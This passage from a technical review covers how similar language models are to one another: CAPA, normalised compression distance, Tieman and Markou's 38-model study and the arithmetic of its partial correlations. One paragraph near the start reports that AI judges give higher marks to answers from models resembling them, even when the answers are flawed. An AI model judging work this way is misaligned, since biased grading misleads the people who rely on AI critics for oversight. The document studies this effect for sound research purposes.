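Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the models in its group that came from other developers. More accurate models had higher CAPA, which agrees with the Helm regression. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite trend for programs, where stronger models shared fewer failures with others. The trend Goel and colleagues found may therefore be specific to exam questions.

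Similarity also affects critics. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others and gave higher marks to models that resembled them. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. A critic may therefore favour plans from a proposer it resembles, including flawed ones.

### How compression measures distance

A file compressor shortens a text by exploiting patterns that it has already met. If it has just processed one text, a second text with the same patterns adds little to the compressed file. Goldman and Kuter used this idea to compare plans. The usual formula is normalised compression distance (NCD), which Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, applied to genomes, music and literature:

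NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] ÷ max(C(x), C(y))

C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together. Suppose C(x) is 100 bytes, C(y) is 120 and C(xy) is 150. The distance is then (150 − 100)/120 = 0.42. If the texts have no patterns in common, C(xy) is 220 bytes and the distance is 1.

Dividing by the longer compressed length makes the difference relative to size. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi point out that two genomes of 18,000 bases that differ in 9,000 are very different, while two genomes of three billion bases with the same number of differences are nearly identical.

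Normalized compression distance (NCD) compares texts without requiring anyone to choose the features in advance, so nobody controls which features dominate the result. When Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used it to group Russian authors' works in English translation, the groups partly followed the translators. The distance also depends on the compressor. *Normalized Information Distance* (2008) describes NCD as a family of distances, one per compressor, that approximate an ideal distance no program can compute.

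Tieman and Markou applied NCD to whole models. Each of their 38 models answered each of the 100 open-ended prompts 50 times. For every pair of models, they compressed the first answer from one together with the first answer from the other, did the same for the remaining answers, and averaged the distances. Their compressor, PPMd, predicts each byte of a text from the bytes before it and updates its predictions as it goes.

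The raw distance mixes two things, the characters that a text contains and the order they come in. If one model formats its answers with many asterisks and another uses none, they will be further apart for that reason alone. To separate the two, Tieman and Markou shuffled the bytes of every answer, which preserves its length and the count of each byte but destroys the order. They made 20 shuffled versions of each answer and computed the distances again. For each prompt, they then fitted a straight line that predicts a pair's raw distance from its shuffled distance, and kept the remainder:

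order-only distance = raw NCD − NCD predicted from the shuffled answers

For example, the raw distance was almost the same for Granite and Hermes (0.675) as for GPT-5.6 and Grok (0.678), but the order-only distances were −0.047 and +0.013, respectively. The answers from Granite and Hermes are therefore more alike in sequence than expected from their characters, while those from GPT-5.6 and Grok are slightly less alike.

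### Measuring shared errors on ten benchmarks

The 38 models also answered questions from ten benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, TruthfulQA and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. Each model answered every question five times, which gives up to 25 pairings of answers per question for any two models. Tieman and Markou's raw score is the same-wrong-answer agreement over these pairings. The score expected by chance is

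expected = [w₁w₂ ÷ (w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂)] × h

where w₁ and w₂ are the two models' error rates. The first factor is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is. The second, h, is the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match, estimated from all the other models. CAPA, by contrast, treats all wrong options as equally attractive. The final score is again (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

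In the invented example with 12 matching wrong answers, at least one model is wrong on 45 questions, so the raw score is 12/45 = 0.27. If other models' wrong answers match 80 per cent of the time, the expected score is 0.18 × 0.8 = 0.14 and the final score is 0.15. These two models' wrong answers also match 80 per cent of the time (12 out of 15), so the final score is positive only because both models are wrong on the same 15 questions, compared with the 9 expected by chance.

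A pair can therefore score high by failing on the same questions, choosing the same wrong options, or both. Tieman and Markou did not separate these two effects, although only failing on the same questions has a clear counterpart in plans.

### A weak association and its arithmetic

The table gives partial rank correlations between distance and shared errors, averaged over the ten benchmarks, with 95 per cent intervals. The correlations control for each pair's average accuracy, as in the audit of model teams, and also for the difference in accuracy between the two models. A negative value means that more distant models share fewer errors.

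| Distance | Accuracy controlled | Accuracy and the other distance controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | −0.019 (−0.108 to +0.070) | +0.160 (+0.074 to +0.246) |
| Compression, order only | −0.148 (−0.245 to −0.050) | −0.216 (−0.309 to −0.122) |

With only accuracy controlled, embedding distance had no clear association with shared errors and order-only compression distance had a weak one. The second column looks more dramatic, since the association for compression strengthens and the one for embeddings turns positive. But the two distances have a rank correlation of 0.789 with each other, and this makes such a change almost automatic. For one distance with the other held fixed, the partial correlation is

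(r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) ÷ √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₁₂²)]

where r₁ is the distance's own correlation with shared errors, r₂ is the other distance's, and r₁₂ is the correlation between the distances. For compression, this gives (−0.148 + 0.019 × 0.789) ÷ 0.614 = −0.216. For embeddings, it gives (−0.019 + 0.148 × 0.789) ÷ 0.608 = +0.161. These match the published values almost exactly, even though the published values average ten benchmarks.

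The second column therefore adds almost no evidence to the first. It repeats the gap between −0.148 and −0.019 for two distances that mostly rise and fall together. Tieman and Markou warn against reading the positive value as a sign that differences in meaning cause shared errors.

The effect is also small. The correlation between compression distance and shared errors is −0.148 with accuracy held fixed, and −0.216 with embedding distance held fixed as well. Squaring these values shows that compression distance accounts for about 2 per cent and 5 per cent of the remaining variation in ranks, respectively. If the values followed a normal distribution, a correlation of −0.216 would mean that, of two pairs of models with similar accuracy and embedding distance, the pair with the greater compression distance has fewer shared errors about 57 per cent of the time. The effect looks much larger when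 the pairs are divided into bands by compression distance, because the average score for shared errors falls by 48 per cent, from 0.167 in the lowest band to 0.086 in the highest. However, that comparison does not hold accuracy fixed.

The association depended considerably on how the researchers controlled for accuracy. It was about −0.14 when they used ranks and −0.110 when they allowed for a curved relationship, but almost zero (−0.026) with the simplest control, which assumed a straight-line relationship with the raw accuracies. They argue that the data support using ranks, and the curved control gave a similar result.

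With embedding distance also controlled, the association was negative on all ten benchmarks. The ten results are not independent, because they all use the same 38 models and distances. When Tieman and Markou resampled the models to account for this, the interval excluded zero on only four benchmarks. The associations were strongest on Humanity's Last Exam (−0.452) and the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond (−0.340), which is encouraging because double-fault was least informative on hard questions.

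With an ordinary compressor, the raw distance correlates with shared errors in the opposite direction. With accuracy controlled, the correlation was +0.101 for the raw distance and +0.150 for the shuffled distance. Picking the models with the greatest raw distance would therefore tend to select pairs with slightly more shared errors.

### Encoder, style and lineage

The comparison used one compressor, PPMd, and one encoder, the small MiniLM model. Average distance also worked poorly with MiniLM in Su and colleagues' tests, so a stronger encoder might predict shared errors where this one did not. In their appendices, Tieman and Markou vary the distance formula, which barely changes the result (−0.209 to −0.216), but they don't vary the encoder. They also show that three other compressors rank pairs of models much as PPMd does, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.96 on a small sample, but they did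 not repeat the analysis of shared errors with those compressors.

A measure of text could predict failures better than a measure of meaning, even though word counts did badly on the office plans, probably because a model's writing habits come from its training. A compressor retains stock phrases, the order in which points come, and the shape of a typical answer, while an encoder trained to capture meaning discards much of this. If two models learned from similar examples, or one learned from the other's output, they may have picked up the same phrases and the same misconceptions, so shared phrases can predict shared errors without causing them.

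Tieman and Markou call their measure "inferred generative-process diversity", though they accept that it does not recover what happens inside a model. The measure may mostly reflect style. Their example of a close pair is two similar one-line titles, and the answers in the more distant pair differ in how much they elaborate. Rewriting every answer in one neutral style before measuring distance, as Terwiesch and colleagues did with product ideas, would test this. If the association with shared errors disappeared, it would have come from style, which a developer can change with a line in the prompt without changing what the model gets wrong.

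Another possible explanation is that models from one developer write alike and make similar errors, and a few such pairs could produce a weak correlation across all 703 pairs. The paper does not analyse same-family pairs separately, and evidence from other studies is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that a shared developer or architecture raised agreement. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on rough numerical estimates, but models from the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others.

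If shared lineage explains the association with shared errors, compression distance adds little when the developers are public, because a buyer can already see which models share a developer. It would be more useful for finding related models whose connection is undisclosed. Text-unicorn and Palmyra-X-v3 might be one such pair. Controlling for shared developer and shared base model would show how much of the association remains.

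### Pairs of models and individual plans

Each distance in the study is an average of up to 5,000 comparisons of answers. It describes a pair of models, not the individual plans they write, so it cannot show which two plans in a batch will fail together. It might help someone choose two models as proposers, although Tieman and Markou did not test whether teams of distant models perform better.

Compressing the plans themselves would not fill that gap. A compressor would probably place office plans A and C close together and A and B far apart, the same error that distinct-2 produces. Incidental choices of wording average out over thousands of answers, leaving a model's lasting habits, but they can make up most of the distance between two short plans.

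Tieman and Markou also measured how much repeated answers from one model differ, but they did not relate those differences to errors. Their study therefore provides no evidence that two dissimilar plans from the same proposer are likely to fail differently.

Evidence about individual candidates requires comparing their own errors. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) did this for formal specifications, which state precisely what a program should do. A solver can prove that two specifications mean the same thing, so the researchers could count how often two wrong ones were wrong in the same way. On tasks from HumanEval+, the rate was 25.23 per cent when a model wrote both specifications in one formal language and 21.88 per cent when it wrote them in two. On LiveCodeBench, the rate was 10.07 per cent with one language and 5.72 per cent with two. This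 method does not work for prose plans, because no solver can prove that two of them mean the same thing.
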